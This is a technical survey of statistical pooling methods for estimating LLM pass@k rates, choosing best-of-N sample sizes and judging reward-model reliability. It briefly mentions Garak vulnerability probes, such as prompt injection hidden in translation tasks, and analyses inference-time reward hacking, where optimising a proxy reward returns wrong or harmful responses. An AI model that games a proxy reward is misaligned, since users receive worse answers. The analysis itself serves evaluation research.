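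Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tested this method and two older ones against 10,000 responses per problem. One older method fits a power law to Pass@k at small k and extends it to larger k. The other also uses a beta distribution, but first sorts the raw success rates into bins, which biases the fit. Maximum likelihood on the counts did at least as well as both for every model, value of k and sampling budget they tried.

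An estimate of the average success rate across a set of problems can be accurate even if it is badly wrong about one of them. In one simulation by Kazdan and colleagues, a single problem has a success rate of 1 in 10,000 and all the others have rates between 10% and 30%. After 1,000 tries at each, the chance of having solved the hard problem is only 9.5%, while the others are practically certain to have been solved. If the set has 100 problems, treating the hard one as certain too would change the average by less than one percentage point. The simulation tested a rule that gives the hardest problems more tries, and the rule beat equal allocation by a wide margin.

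Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues use similar models on three sets of coding tasks in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, again to estimate curves for the whole dataset. They found that adding a separate group for tasks the language model never solves was particularly informative when many tasks had success rates near zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) explains why this work concentrates on datasets. A posterior for one question's success rate is enough to put error bars on Pass@k for that question, but a single figure for the whole dataset calls for a hierarchical model.

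With only a few draws per prompt, even a very large dataset can't fully determine the distribution of failure rates across prompts. Suppose each prompt gets two labelled draws. If 10% of prompts fail half the time and the rest never fail, then 92.5% of prompts will show no failures, 5% will show one and 2.5% will show two. The proportions are exactly the same if about 4% of prompts fail 80% of the time and the rest fail 2% of the time. But a prompt with two failures should get an estimate of 50% in the first case and 79% in the second. A fitted beta distribution gives 66%, and it fits the data no better than either alternative.

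*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that two distributions that imply the same proportions of counts produce indistinguishable data, however many prompts are sampled. Only more draws per prompt can separate them. This ambiguity affects the estimate for a single prompt more than it affects Pass@k at small k, because Pass@k is the same under both distributions up to k = 2.

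### Grouping prompts by meaning

*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* reports the widest range of gains. Its clustering model gives similar prompts the same success rate. In five-fold cross-validation, clustering lowered the mean absolute error on held-out data by 4% to 73%. The tests used four sets of 36 to 64 prompts from Garak, a tool that probes language models for vulnerabilities. Two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, each answered every prompt 25 times.

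Both ends of the range come from Mamba-2.8B. For prompts that try to make the model print raw terminal control codes, using the clusters reduced the error from 45.5 to 12.2. For prompts that hide an instruction inside a translation task, it reduced the error only from 22.5 to 21.7, even though the embeddings of these prompts were more strongly clustered. Presumably the clusters help only when similarly worded attacks also succeed at similar rates.

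One of the comparison models gave every prompt its own success rate, and another gave all prompts the same rate. Their errors were almost identical, and on the control-code prompts both were 45.5. A model with a separate rate for each prompt should do far better than that if it was fitted to some of that prompt's responses, so the test seems to have held out whole prompts. If so, the 73% measures how well neighbouring prompts predict a prompt that has no responses yet. That is useful for a new prompt, but it doesn't show how much clusters improve an estimate made from four or eight responses.

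The gains are also averages over prompts. A prompt unlike the others in its cluster could have a large error even if the cluster's average error is small. The researchers suggest letting success rates vary within clusters as a future extension.

### Topics and whole benchmarks

Before these studies, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) showed in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* that pooling improves accuracy estimates for topics within a benchmark. They shrank each topic's observed accuracy towards a regression prediction, as in the Fay–Herriot model. Some topics have little data. For example, HellaSwag, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, has only a few questions on some sports.

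They tested four small language models on several datasets, each with 40 to just over 200 topics or similar subgroups. They drew a small sample from each dataset 1,000 times and compared the estimates with accuracy on the full data. On multiple-choice questions, the average squared error of the pooled estimates was 30% lower than that of the topics' own averages and 20% lower than that of the regression alone.

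Pooling didn't always help. It raised the average squared error from 0.0010 to 0.0016 on tasks that required exact written answers in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. BIG-bench topics tend to be large, so their own averages were already precise, and the regression predicted those averages badly. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test with noisier topic scores, pooling cut the error by more than half.

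The 95% confidence intervals were 20% narrower with pooling, and on most datasets they contained the true accuracy at least 90% of the time. That coverage rate is also an average over topics, so it would be 90% if the intervals for 90 topics had 95% coverage and those for ten had 45%. Fogliato and colleagues plot the errors of individual topics on four datasets, which comes closer to showing the worst cases than most of this work does, but their conclusions are about the averages for small and large topics.

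They tested the covariates by refitting the regression without one group at a time. Precision fell most without the language models' confidence scores and the terms that let each model have its own average. Removing the text embeddings made little difference, so in this data it was more useful to know which model gave the answers than what the questions were about.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, offers software for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) say it is especially useful when an evaluation has fewer than 20 data points, but their first example has thousands. They estimate the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Both estimates are close to the raw averages because each domain has so much data that pooling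 barely changes them.

Luettgau and colleagues argue that the conventional standard errors in this example are misleadingly narrow, but they compare them with 95% intervals, which should be about twice as wide on each side. An ordinary 95% interval for the coding score would be 47% plus or minus about 3 points, very close to their interval of 44% to 49%. The overall score changes more. Their model gives the two domains equal weight, which puts the overall score midway between them, while an average over all questions would be about 78%. This difference doesn't mean that either estimate is more accurate.

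The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* page reports data on AI agents, which are closer to the operator's problem. The data come from four models run on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI assistants, with ten attempts per task. Success rates clustered near 0% and 100%, with some tasks always solved and others never solved. A beta-binomial model, which leaves more room for real differences between tasks, fitted these data better than a binomial model.

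When most tasks have success rates near 0% or 100%, pooling can improve the estimate for any single task only slightly. Suppose the rates follow a Beta(0.2, 0.2) distribution, which is concentrated near those two extremes and has a mean of 50%. After ten successes in ten attempts, the estimate is 10.2/10.4, or 98%, with only 4% of the weight on the mean. Pulling the estimate halfway to the mean would give about 75%, a success rate that hardly any tasks have. Luettgau and colleagues use the model to estimate how reasoning effort and difficulty affect performance, and do not test its estimates for single tasks.

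*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) compares hierarchical models with simpler methods on similar evaluations. The hierarchical estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples whole groups of results. This is good evidence that the hierarchical estimates are stable, but not that they are accurate, since even an estimate that ignored the data would be stable.

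### Bayesian estimates without pooling

A Bayesian method doesn't have to share information between prompts. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) give each question its own uniform prior, which treats every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After k successes in n draws, the estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This shrinks the observed success rate towards 50%, as if the question had one extra success and one extra failure, regardless of the results on other questions.

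This prior works badly for rare failures. In the example with 1,000 prompts, it would put the failure rate at 10% for a prompt with no failures in eight draws and at 40% for one with three. The estimates would average 14%, although only 5% of the responses failed.

But Hariri and colleagues want to rank language models, and the prior doesn't change the ranking if all models answer the same questions the same number of times. It adjusts every model's average by the same formula, so the models stay in the same order as under plain accuracy. They ranked 11 models on four sets of competition mathematics problems, with 80 responses per question. On two of the sets, their ranking settled after an average of 44 and 27 responses per question, against about 70 and 49 for Pass@k. On a third set, it often failed to settle within 80. These results show an advantage over Pass@k, but not whether pooling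 across questions would help.

Hariri and colleagues also simulated borrowing across model versions, using results from an older version as the prior for a new one on the same questions. One to four old trials per question improved the ranking when there were up to about five new trials. With eight or sixteen old trials, the ranking was better at first but became worse than with no prior as new trials accumulated. The old data had a fixed weight, however much the model had changed. A hierarchical model could estimate that weight from how much the two versions disagree across questions.

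### When the gain is large

At its best, pooling reduces the average squared error by the shrinkage weight w. For failure rates with a mean of 5% and a beta distribution, the largest possible reductions with a common mean are:

| Draws per prompt | True rates vary widely (SD 15 points) | True rates vary moderately (SD 6.6 points) | True rates vary little (SD 2.2 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
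| 4 | 20% | 71% | 96% |
| 8 | 11% | 56% | 93% |
| 16 | 6% | 38% | 86% |
| 64 | 2% | 14% | 61% |

The measured results follow the same pattern. Zeng and colleagues' gains got smaller as the number of responses rose, and Fogliato and colleagues found pooling most useful for topics with 15 or fewer questions. When Zeng and colleagues trained on mixtures of easier and harder logic puzzles, a wider range of difficulty led to less shrinkage. Accuracy still improved in every mixture, from 20% to 26% in the most uniform one and from 31% to 34% in the most varied.

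Similar success rates seem to matter more than similar subjects, although subject has some effect. Zeng and colleagues mixed two kinds of puzzle that a model solved about equally often, 13% and 15% of the time. A weight of about 0.4 was still best for the mixture, but it reduced the variance of the gradient by only 5%, compared with 15% and 12% for the two kinds separately.

The number of prompts matters because the operator has to estimate the weight. Batches of 64 were enough for a clear gain in Zeng and colleagues' experiments. However, near-duplicate prompts add little information about how much prompts differ. *Correcting Prompt Dependence* found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the effective number of prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, a set of 64 prompts is equivalent to about 11 independent ones.

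Estimating the weight is hardest when prompts differ very little. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how AI agents improve, uses a beta prior to smooth noisy success counts. On some tasks the counts varied slightly less than chance would predict, so the fitted prior produced complete pooling. The researchers avoid this by capping a + b at 100, but pooling at the cap is still very strong when there are only a few trials.

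Covariates are most useful when they predict the quantity being estimated, as the model-specific terms did for Fogliato and colleagues. But on their BIG-bench tasks with written answers, the regression alone had almost 20 times the squared error of the raw averages. Pooling limited the resulting error by giving the regression's predictions little weight, but it couldn't make those predictions useful.

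A large percentage gain can also mean that the data contain little information about individual prompts. In these models, the pooled estimates capture a share 1 − w of the true variance between prompts. When true rates vary little and each prompt gets eight draws, pooling removes 93% of the squared error, but the estimates capture only 7% of that variance. They are accurate mainly because most prompts are close to the average, and they barely separate the few prompts that fail more often from the rest.

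## Does pooling help decide how many responses to sample?

After sampling a few responses to a prompt, an operator should sample another only if the expected rise in the best score is worth the extra compute. Most methods estimate that rise either from the prompt's own scores alone or entirely from a model trained on other prompts. The few that combine the two save samples or improve the estimates, but one of them, set to 95% confidence, stopped after a single sample on every test question for two of three language models.

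### What one more draw is worth

With B as the best score so far and R as the next one, the expected rise equals the area under the upper tail of the score distribution:

E[max(0, R − B)] = ∫ P(R > x) dx, from x = B upwards

Scores below B contribute nothing, so after a few draws the lower half of the distribution hardly matters. The mean drops out too, because the arbitrary offsets that make mean scores hard to pool raise R and B equally. The spread does matter, since doubling the distances between scores doubles the gain, and so does the shape of the upper tail. For three distributions that all have a standard deviation of 1, the average gain from a given draw is:

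| Shape of the score distribution | 5th draw | 17th draw | 65th draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (a hard upper limit) | 0.12 | 0.011 | 0.0008 |
| Normal | 0.13 | 0.028 | 0.006 |
| Exponential (a long upper tail) | 0.20 | 0.059 | 0.015 |

By the 65th draw, the gains differ almost twentyfold between prompts that could have the same mean and spread. It is hard to tell from a prompt's own scores which row it belongs to, because sixteen draws contain, on average, less than one response from the top 5%. A prompt has the least data of its own in the tail, so in principle data from other prompts could help most there.

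### Sharing a budget without sharing information

AdaBoN, the method of Raman and colleagues, divides a fixed budget of responses among a batch of prompts. It first samples the same number of responses to each prompt, then estimates each prompt's score distribution by placing a small bell curve on every observed score and averaging the curves. It uses these estimates to calculate how much another response would raise each prompt's expected best score, and assigns the remaining responses one at a time to the prompt with the largest expected gain. Each further response to a prompt adds less to the expected best score than the one before, so this greedy procedure finds the best allocation for the estimated distributions.

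In Raman and colleagues' example, two prompts with success rates of 95% and 5% share 50 draws. Exploring with ten draws per prompt, instead of splitting all the draws equally, raised the expected number of prompts with at least one success from 1.72 to 1.87. The whole gain comes from the hard prompt, whose chance of at least one success rises from 72% (1 − 0.95^25) with an equal share to 87% (1 − 0.95^40) when it can get up to 40 draws.

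An operator who knew both success rates in advance could reach 1.91 with two draws on the easy prompt and 48 on the hard one. AdaBoN falls short of this because eight of its ten exploratory draws on the easy prompt achieve almost nothing. If all ten exploratory draws on the hard prompt fail, its raw success rate is zero, which would make another draw look worthless. But if earlier prompts had shown that success rates are usually near 95% or near 5%, ten failures would suggest a rate near 5%, and the operator would keep drawing.

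Raman and colleagues tested AdaBoN on 12 pairs of language model and reward model, with 50 batches of prompts. It beat equal allocation at the same budget and remained competitive when equal allocation had 20% more draws. Its advantage grew with batch size. However, AdaBoN does no statistical pooling, because the prompts in a batch share only the budget, and the scores on one prompt never change the estimated distribution for another.

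In 2024, Damani and colleagues trained an auxiliary model to predict, from the prompt alone, how much reward additional samples would add, and they allocated a batch's budget by those predictions. This resembles the Fay–Herriot estimate for an area with no survey respondents, which relies entirely on the regression prediction. The method needs no exploratory draws, but Jacobson and colleagues note that the operator has to retrain the predictor for each new domain, language model, decoding strategy or budget. Two prompts with the same features also get the same prediction, even if one of them is unusual.

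Such predictions are useful only if they differ between prompts. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that chooses how many responses to sample for each question, based on an estimated success probability and a target, such as a 90% chance of at least one success. If the responses are independent, a question with a 50% success rate needs 4 and one with a 5% success rate needs 45. Before calibration, the reward model's scores put nearly all the probability in the same narrow range, so they were not useful for deciding how many responses each question needed.

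### Stopping on a single prompt

If the operator knew a prompt's score distribution, the best stopping rule would be simple. It comes from the Pandora's box problem, in which a person pays to open boxes with random prizes and keeps the best one. For a cost c per draw, the rule uses the threshold τ that satisfies

E[max(0, R − τ)] = c

The operator keeps drawing responses until one scores at least τ. For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a cost of 0.02 per draw, τ is 1.66 above the mean. About 5% of draws exceed this, so the operator draws 21 responses on average.

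In *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025) adapt the rule to unknown distributions. After a minimum number of draws, they exponentiate the scores and fit an exponential distribution to those above the median. They then calculate an optimistic τ from the fit, so the rule errs towards drawing more.

A cost of 0.02 would mean different things on different prompts, because the scale of the scores varies. Kalayci and colleagues therefore convert each score v to an acceptance rate

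min{2e^v / (e^v + e^κ), 1}

where κ is the estimated 99th percentile of the prompt's scores. A response at κ or above counts as 1, a response one point below it counts as 0.54, and a response three points below it counts as 0.09. The offset cancels, so costs become comparable between a prompt with scores around 3 and one with scores around −2.

The tests covered 200 prompts, four language models and two reward models, with 960 responses drawn for each combination. For acceptance targets of 0.75 and above, the adaptive method needed 15% to 35% fewer draws than a fixed N that gave the same quality. When both used the same average number of draws, the adaptive method won more than 54% of comparisons at most cost settings, where 50% would mean no difference. The method assumes the same shape of tail for every prompt but estimates the tail's parameters from each prompt's own scores.

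*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a Bayesian model of a single prompt, in which scores follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. It starts with a Jeffreys prior, a standard way to represent having no information about either. After each draw, BEACON updates the posterior and calculates the expected gain from continuing, allowing for several more draws. It stops when this gain no longer exceeds the penalty for further sampling. A table computed in advance makes the calculation fast enough for live use.

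BEACON always draws at least three responses because of its prior. Under that prior, the predicted distribution of the next score after k draws is a t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. After two draws, its tail is so heavy that the expected gain from another draw is infinite, so the rule can't stop until a third draw makes the expected gain finite.

On sets of competition mathematics problems, with one of the two reward models tested, BEACON came close to best-of-32:

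| Language model | Accuracy with 32 draws | Accuracy with BEACON | Average draws with BEACON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 33.4% | 32.8% | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.2% | 54.0% | 6.5 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 95.5% | 94.8% | 5.0 |

This is a large reduction in draws for a loss of about one point, but 32 draws is an easy baseline to beat. Extra draws add less and less, so setting N to 7 for every problem would probably also have kept much of the accuracy. The equal-budget comparison by Kalayci and colleagues is a harder test of whether adapting N helps, and it showed a modest advantage.

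BEACON also replaces any new score below the first percentile of the predicted distribution with the current mean before updating its posterior. Wan and colleagues do this because the best score depends on the upper tail, and a few terrible responses would otherwise inflate the estimated spread and prolong sampling. This is reasonable for finding a high score. But a response may score very low because it is harmful, and the posterior then counts it as typical. That makes the posterior unsuitable for judging how risky the prompt is.

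### What other prompts could add to three scores

In the earlier question about the South African president, the first three responses scored 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4. With BEACON's prior, the expected gain from one more draw is 0.18. The estimate is this high because three scores give little information about the spread, so a very wide distribution is still possible under the prior.

Suppose the operator knows from thousands of other prompts that scores on one prompt typically have a standard deviation of 0.4. Using that value with the same three scores lowers the expected gain to 0.04. If the penalty per draw is 0.10, BEACON would draw again, while a one-draw lookahead rule that used the pooled standard deviation would stop. Even if this saves a draw only occasionally, the savings add up over many ordinary prompts.

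Suppose this prompt is unusual and its scores have a true standard deviation of 1.2. Three draws from it will land at least this close together about 11% of the time. The next draw is then worth 0.36, more than three times its cost, but the rule with the pooled spread stops anyway. A prior that let the spread vary between prompts would reduce this error but couldn't remove it, because three scores that happen to be close together look the same whichever prompt they come from.

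A prior for the spread also has to be specific to the reward model. Jacobson and colleagues measured the typical spread for three reward models, each with four language models and two sets of prompts. It ranged from 0.63 to 0.97 for two of the reward models and was below 0.01 for the third.

### Priors from related questions

When questions have short answers, a system can sample several solutions and return the most common answer instead of the one with the highest score. The operator then has to decide when the leading answer is far enough ahead to stop sampling. *Best-of-Infinity*, by Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, is one paper that uses answer agreement to choose N, the number of responses.

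Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, add a prior from related questions. Each earlier question contributes a list of answer frequencies, such as 80%, 15% and 5%, without the answers themselves. These lists show how much a model's answers tend to vary. For a new question, the method starts by treating every list as equally likely. After each sampled response, it updates those probabilities using the counts of the two leading answers and the combined count of all the others. It stops when the posterior probability that the leading answer is the model's most common one reaches a set threshold.

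They compared this with an existing rule that uses an uninformative prior. The lists came from 70% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and the remaining 30% served as the test. At 95% confidence, the results were:

| Language model | Average draws, uninformative → pooled | Found the most common answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5.28 → 1.00 | 99.6% → 95.3% | 87.2% → 86.3% |
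| GPT-4o mini | 5.10 → 1.00 | 100% → 96.9% | 86.0% → 85.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.55 → 4.58 | 99.6% → 97.4% | 90.4% → 88.6% |

With the pooled prior, the rule used 80% fewer draws for the first two models and still met the 95% target on average. But it averaged 1.00 draws per question, so it never drew a second response. After one draw, the posterior probability that the drawn answer is the most common one equals the average share of the top answer across the earlier questions, so it is the same for every new question. If that average is above 95%, the rule stops after one draw on every question.

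Suppose that on 90% of questions the language model gives the same answer every time, and on the rest it splits 55% to 45% between two answers. The average top share is then 95.5%. The rule pools completely at the first draw, so it stops there for every question, with no second draw to correct a mistake. It picks the less common answer on 45% of the split questions. The overall error rate is 4.5%, which is within the target, but all the errors are on the questions that needed more draws.

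Raising the confidence to 99% restores most of the draws. The pooled rule takes 5.1 to 9.1 draws on average, compared with 7.6 to 12.0 for the uninformative prior. For Llama, the pooled rule found the most common answer 98.6% of the time, slightly below the 99% target.

A stopping rule with an uninformative prior can also stop too soon. In a simulation by Huang and colleagues where the top answer made up 50% of responses, the existing rule at 70% confidence stopped after one response and was right half the time. The exact Bayesian rule, with the true frequencies as its prior, drew about four responses and was right 75% of the time.

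A pooled prior can also increase the number of draws needed if it includes distributions that are easy to confuse. Huang and colleagues give an example with two candidate lists of answer frequencies, one starting with 51% and 10% and the other with 49% and 48%. If the rule tracks only the leading answer, a share near 50% fits the winner on the first list but also the runner-up on the second. For high confidence levels, their formula implies over 80 times as many draws as with no prior. Tracking the second answer as well avoids this, and the pooled rule then needs fewer draws than the rule without a prior as the required confidence approaches 100%. That guarantee assumes the new question's true frequencies are among the candidates. Huang and colleagues leave open what happens with a biased prior.

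### Learning a correction from other prompts

The most direct comparison of pooled and unpooled estimates for reward scores comes from Jacobson and colleagues, whose method draws a first batch and then decides whether to draw a second. They replace each score by its percentile among all the responses the language model could give to that prompt. Percentiles are uniform on every prompt, so the gain from N more draws has one formula everywhere. If u is the percentile of the best score so far, written as a fraction, the expected rise is

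N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1)

The conversion to percentiles also removes differences in spread between prompts. A rise from the 90th to the 95th percentile counts the same whether a prompt's responses are almost equally good or differ greatly. The savings therefore come from stopping after a lucky first batch, not from giving hard prompts more draws than easy ones.

The true percentile u of the first batch's best score is unknown. One estimate uses only the first batch, with the same kind of tail fit that Kalayci and colleagues use. The pooled alternative is a regression that predicts a beta distribution for u from features of the first batch. It is trained on 50 other prompts, where the true percentiles are nearly known because each prompt has 960 scored responses. This is a form of empirical Bayes, because the other prompts determine how much weight each feature gets.

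Jacobson and colleagues tested both estimates on 24 combinations of language model, reward model and dataset. The errors below are for the expected gain from a second batch of the same size, in percentile points:

| First batch | Typical error, own scores only | Typical error, with other prompts | Bias, own scores only | Bias, with other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9 | 14.4 | −26% | +7% |
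| 5 | 10.0 | 9.5 | −27% | +2% |
| 10 | 6.4 | 5.4 | −65% | +2% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 2.9 | −58% | −3% |
| 80 | 0.90 | 0.78 | −41% | +4% |
| 320 | 0.47 | 0.21 | −17% | +10% |

When the gain from one more draw is estimated from a prompt's own scores, the estimate is much too low and sampling stops too soon, so pooling leads to more sampling here. Part of the bias comes from ignoring uncertainty about u. Suppose u is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.0. One more draw would add 0.005 in the first case and nothing in the second, an average of 0.0025. Calculating the gain at the average u of 0.95 gives only 0.00125, half as much.

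Unlike the gains from ordinary shrinkage, the gain from the regression does not shrink with more draws. The relative gain is largest at 320 draws, because the regression mostly corrects a systematic error in the fitted curve that extra draws do not remove.

The small gain at two and five draws doesn't show that pooling is useless there, because the comparison doesn't test whether a pooled spread would help, as in the example with three scores. With fewer than ten draws, the own-scores method can't fit its tail and uses a constant for every prompt. At five draws or fewer, the regression gets only the relative positions of the scores, not how far apart they are.

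When Jacobson and colleagues trained the regression on a different language model, reward model and dataset, its error rose by at most a tenth and stayed below that of the own-scores estimate at every batch size. They did not run the stopping rule with these transferred estimates.

With the matching regression and no penalty for waiting time, the rule reached the quality of best-of-40 with 10% fewer draws. It would have needed 25% fewer with the true percentiles, so better percentile estimates could reduce the number of draws further.

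For live systems, the rule also uses how long the first batch took. A slow first batch usually means that the second will be slow too, so the rule requires a larger expected gain to continue. In simulations where a batch's time was proportional to its size and one second counted as much as 100 draws, this raised the saving in combined time and draws from 10% to 28%. When a batch's time didn't depend on its size, the rule saved almost nothing, because one large batch was already nearly the best choice.

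LAND, a 2026 method by Oostermeijer and Jones, is closer to textbook empirical Bayes. According to Jacobson and colleagues, it fits a mixture of score distributions on calibration prompts, updates that mixture with each new prompt's scores, and stops sampling when the expected improvement falls below a set threshold. A clean test of pooling would run the same stopping rule twice on the same prompts, once with the fitted prior and once with an uninformative one like BEACON's. Huang and colleagues come close to this test for answer agreement, but their baseline differs in both its stopping rule and its prior.

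The methods cover the whole range from no pooling to complete pooling:

| Method | What it takes from other prompts | Degree of pooling |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoN | Nothing | None |
| BEACON (Wan and colleagues) | Nothing | None |
| Pandora's box rule (Kalayci and colleagues) | Nothing | None |
| Latency-aware rule (Jacobson and colleagues) | Typical spread, and a learned correction | Partial |
| LAND | A mixture of score distributions | Partial |
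| Related-question prior (Huang and colleagues) | Lists of answer frequencies | Complete at the first draw, then partial |
| Damani and colleagues | The entire prediction | Complete among prompts with the same features |

### Higher scores and safer responses

All these rules optimize for a high proxy reward or for agreement between answers, neither of which is the same as safety or even correctness. In the example about the South African president, the pooled rule stops after three draws and returns a response that names Ramaphosa. BEACON draws a fourth response, which scores 1.5, and gives the user the wrong name, Zuma. BEACON still does better by its own measure, which adds 0.3 for the higher reward and subtracts only 0.10 for the extra draw.

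Agreement has the same weakness. In the CommonsenseQA data, the most common answer was correct on 87.6% of questions. On the other 12.4%, even a rule that always identifies the most common answer returns a wrong one.

If the operator cared about true reward, another draw could have negative value, and averages over prompts would then be a poor guide for choosing N. *Whether or Where?* (2026) points out that a quality curve averaged over easy and hard prompts can have several turning points even when each prompt's curve has a single peak. Hierarchical stopping rules for evaluations, such as those in *Knowing When to Stop*, stop when an estimate is precise enough rather than when a good response has been found.

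Adaptive allocation can direct extra draws to the prompts where they do the most harm. In AdaBoN's example, the hard prompt can get up to 40 draws because only 5% of its responses score 1. The allocation would be the same if those responses were harmful and the reward model scored them highest by mistake. The chance of returning a harmful response would then rise from 5% with one draw to 87% with 40.

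## Can pooling show where a reward model is unreliable?

Pooling can reveal kinds of prompts on which a reward model tends to misjudge responses, but it usually can't identify an individual prompt where the model fails. Estimating reliability requires labels of true quality, and few operators have more than a handful for any prompt. With so few labels, a prompt on which the reward model gets most comparisons wrong is hard to distinguish from an ordinary prompt with an unlucky sample.

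### Why more scores don't help

Scores alone can't show whether a reward model ranks the responses to a prompt correctly or in reverse, even when they are pooled across prompts. The same set of scores could match true quality on every prompt, or match it everywhere except on questions about poisons, where the order is reversed. A method that uses only scores has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer.

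Labels resolve the ambiguity, but they cost more than scores. In *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to label 256 responses to each of 100 prompts, averaging ten ratings per response. This cost $199.30, or about $2 per prompt, so labelling a million prompts this way would cost about $2 million. Human labels would cost far more, and GPT-4's labels show only how well a reward model agrees with GPT-4.

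Chen and colleagues used the labels to calculate a reliability metric called RETA. For each prompt, it takes the responses with the highest proxy rewards, such as the top 5%, and divides their average true quality by the average for all responses. A value of 1 means that the reward model does no better than a random choice. RETA suits best-of-N sampling better than pairwise accuracy does, because pairwise accuracy gives mistakes among the worst responses as much weight as mistakes among the best. It is also steadier than plotting the quality of the single winner, because the top 5% of 256 responses is about 13 responses. But with eight labelled responses to a prompt, the top 5% is less than one response, and the published metric is an average over prompts.

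### True reward can fall as N grows

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, measured how accuracy changes with N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. They stored 512 responses to each of 1,319 test prompts and repeated this for three small language models. With one of their two reward models, OASST, the average score of the returned response kept rising with N while accuracy peaked and then fell. The other reward model, Skywork, did much better. Compared with a single draw, best-of-256 changed accuracy as follows:

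| Language model | With OASST | With Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +4.2 points | +23.7 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.5 points | +15.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 4B | −1.5 points | +3.1 points |

For Qwen with OASST, no larger N that they tried beat a single draw.

Schweisthal and colleagues then tested how well an operator could choose N with one labelled response for each of 3,973 other prompts. A label is informative about best-of-N only if best-of-N would be likely to return the labelled response. If a fraction u of the prompt's responses score lower, best-of-N returns that response N·u^(N−1) times as often as a single draw would, and the method weights its label by this number. For N = 256, the weight is about 20 at the 99th percentile and under 1 below about the 98th. Most labels therefore have little weight, and the 3,973 together carry about as much information on best-of-256 as 25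 equally weighted ones. Even with a regression to reduce the noise, the 95% confidence intervals for average accuracy at N = 256 were 13 to 36 points wide.

That is the uncertainty about an average over all prompts, and it is already large enough to cause bad choices of N. For Qwen with OASST, choosing the N with the highest estimated accuracy did worse than a single draw in 73% of repetitions. A more cautious rule reduced this to 14% by staying at N = 1 unless the lower confidence bound on the improvement over a single draw was above zero for some N.

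These percentages count repetitions in which average accuracy fell, and don't show how many prompts got worse answers. Gemma's gain of 4.2 points with OASST is a net gain of 56 correct answers. Best-of-256 could have corrected 56 wrong answers and spoiled no right ones, or corrected 120 and spoiled 64. Schweisthal and colleagues suggest, as future work, learning a separate N for each prompt.

### One best N for every prompt

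Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derived a condition for the N at which true reward peaks. Let u be the percentile of a response's proxy reward, written as a fraction, and let r(u) be the average true reward of responses at that percentile. The percentile of the best of N draws has density N·u^(N−1), so the expected true reward is

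∫ r(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, from 0 to 1

At the peak, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

∫ r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + N ln u is negative when u is below e^(−1/N) and positive above it. For N = 16, the boundary is at the 94th percentile. A slight increase in N makes best-of-N less likely to return a response from below the boundary and more likely to return one from above it. The increase helps as long as the responses that become more likely are better, on weighted average, than those that become less likely. HedgeTune, the algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, takes a set of responses with both proxy and true rewards, solves the equation numerically and rounds the solution to a whole number.

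They also state that expected true reward has at most one turning point as N grows, whatever bounded form the true reward takes, but this is too general. Suppose the responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles and above the 99.9th are correct, and all others are wrong. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer 40% of the time for N = 1, 60% for N = 4, 5% for N = 50 and 99% for N = 5,000. There is at most one turning point if r(u) has at most one, for example if quality rises with the score and then drops at the very top. Otherwise, the equation can have several solutions, and one may be the worst N instead of the best.

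HedgeTune calibrates N once and uses it for every prompt. This is complete pooling, because r(u) is an average curve over all the calibration prompts. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, and a second reward model stood in for true quality. The resulting 10 million or so labels were enough to study prompts individually, but for each proxy reward model they looked for one peak in the average across prompts.

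To see what a single N can cost, suppose an operator has 1,000 prompts of two kinds. On 900 of them, 30% of responses are right and the reward model always scores right answers above wrong ones. On the other 100, 90% of responses are right but the reward model always prefers wrong ones. A correct calibration finds that the best single N is 14:

| | Share right with one draw | Share right with N = 14 |
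|---|---|---|
| 900 prompts with a reliable reward model | 30% | 99% |
| 100 prompts with a reversed reward model | 90% | 23% |
| All 1,000 prompts | 36% | 92% |

This choice gives the best average, but for the 100 prompts it turns a usually right answer into a usually wrong one, and the average doesn't show this.

### How much an imperfect reward model costs

In theory, too, the right N depends on how reliable the reward model is on the prompt at hand. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, define its error ε on a prompt as the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the language model's responses. They compare best-of-N with some better source of responses. Their bound on the shortfall in true reward is, apart from constants and logarithms,

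C/N + ε√N

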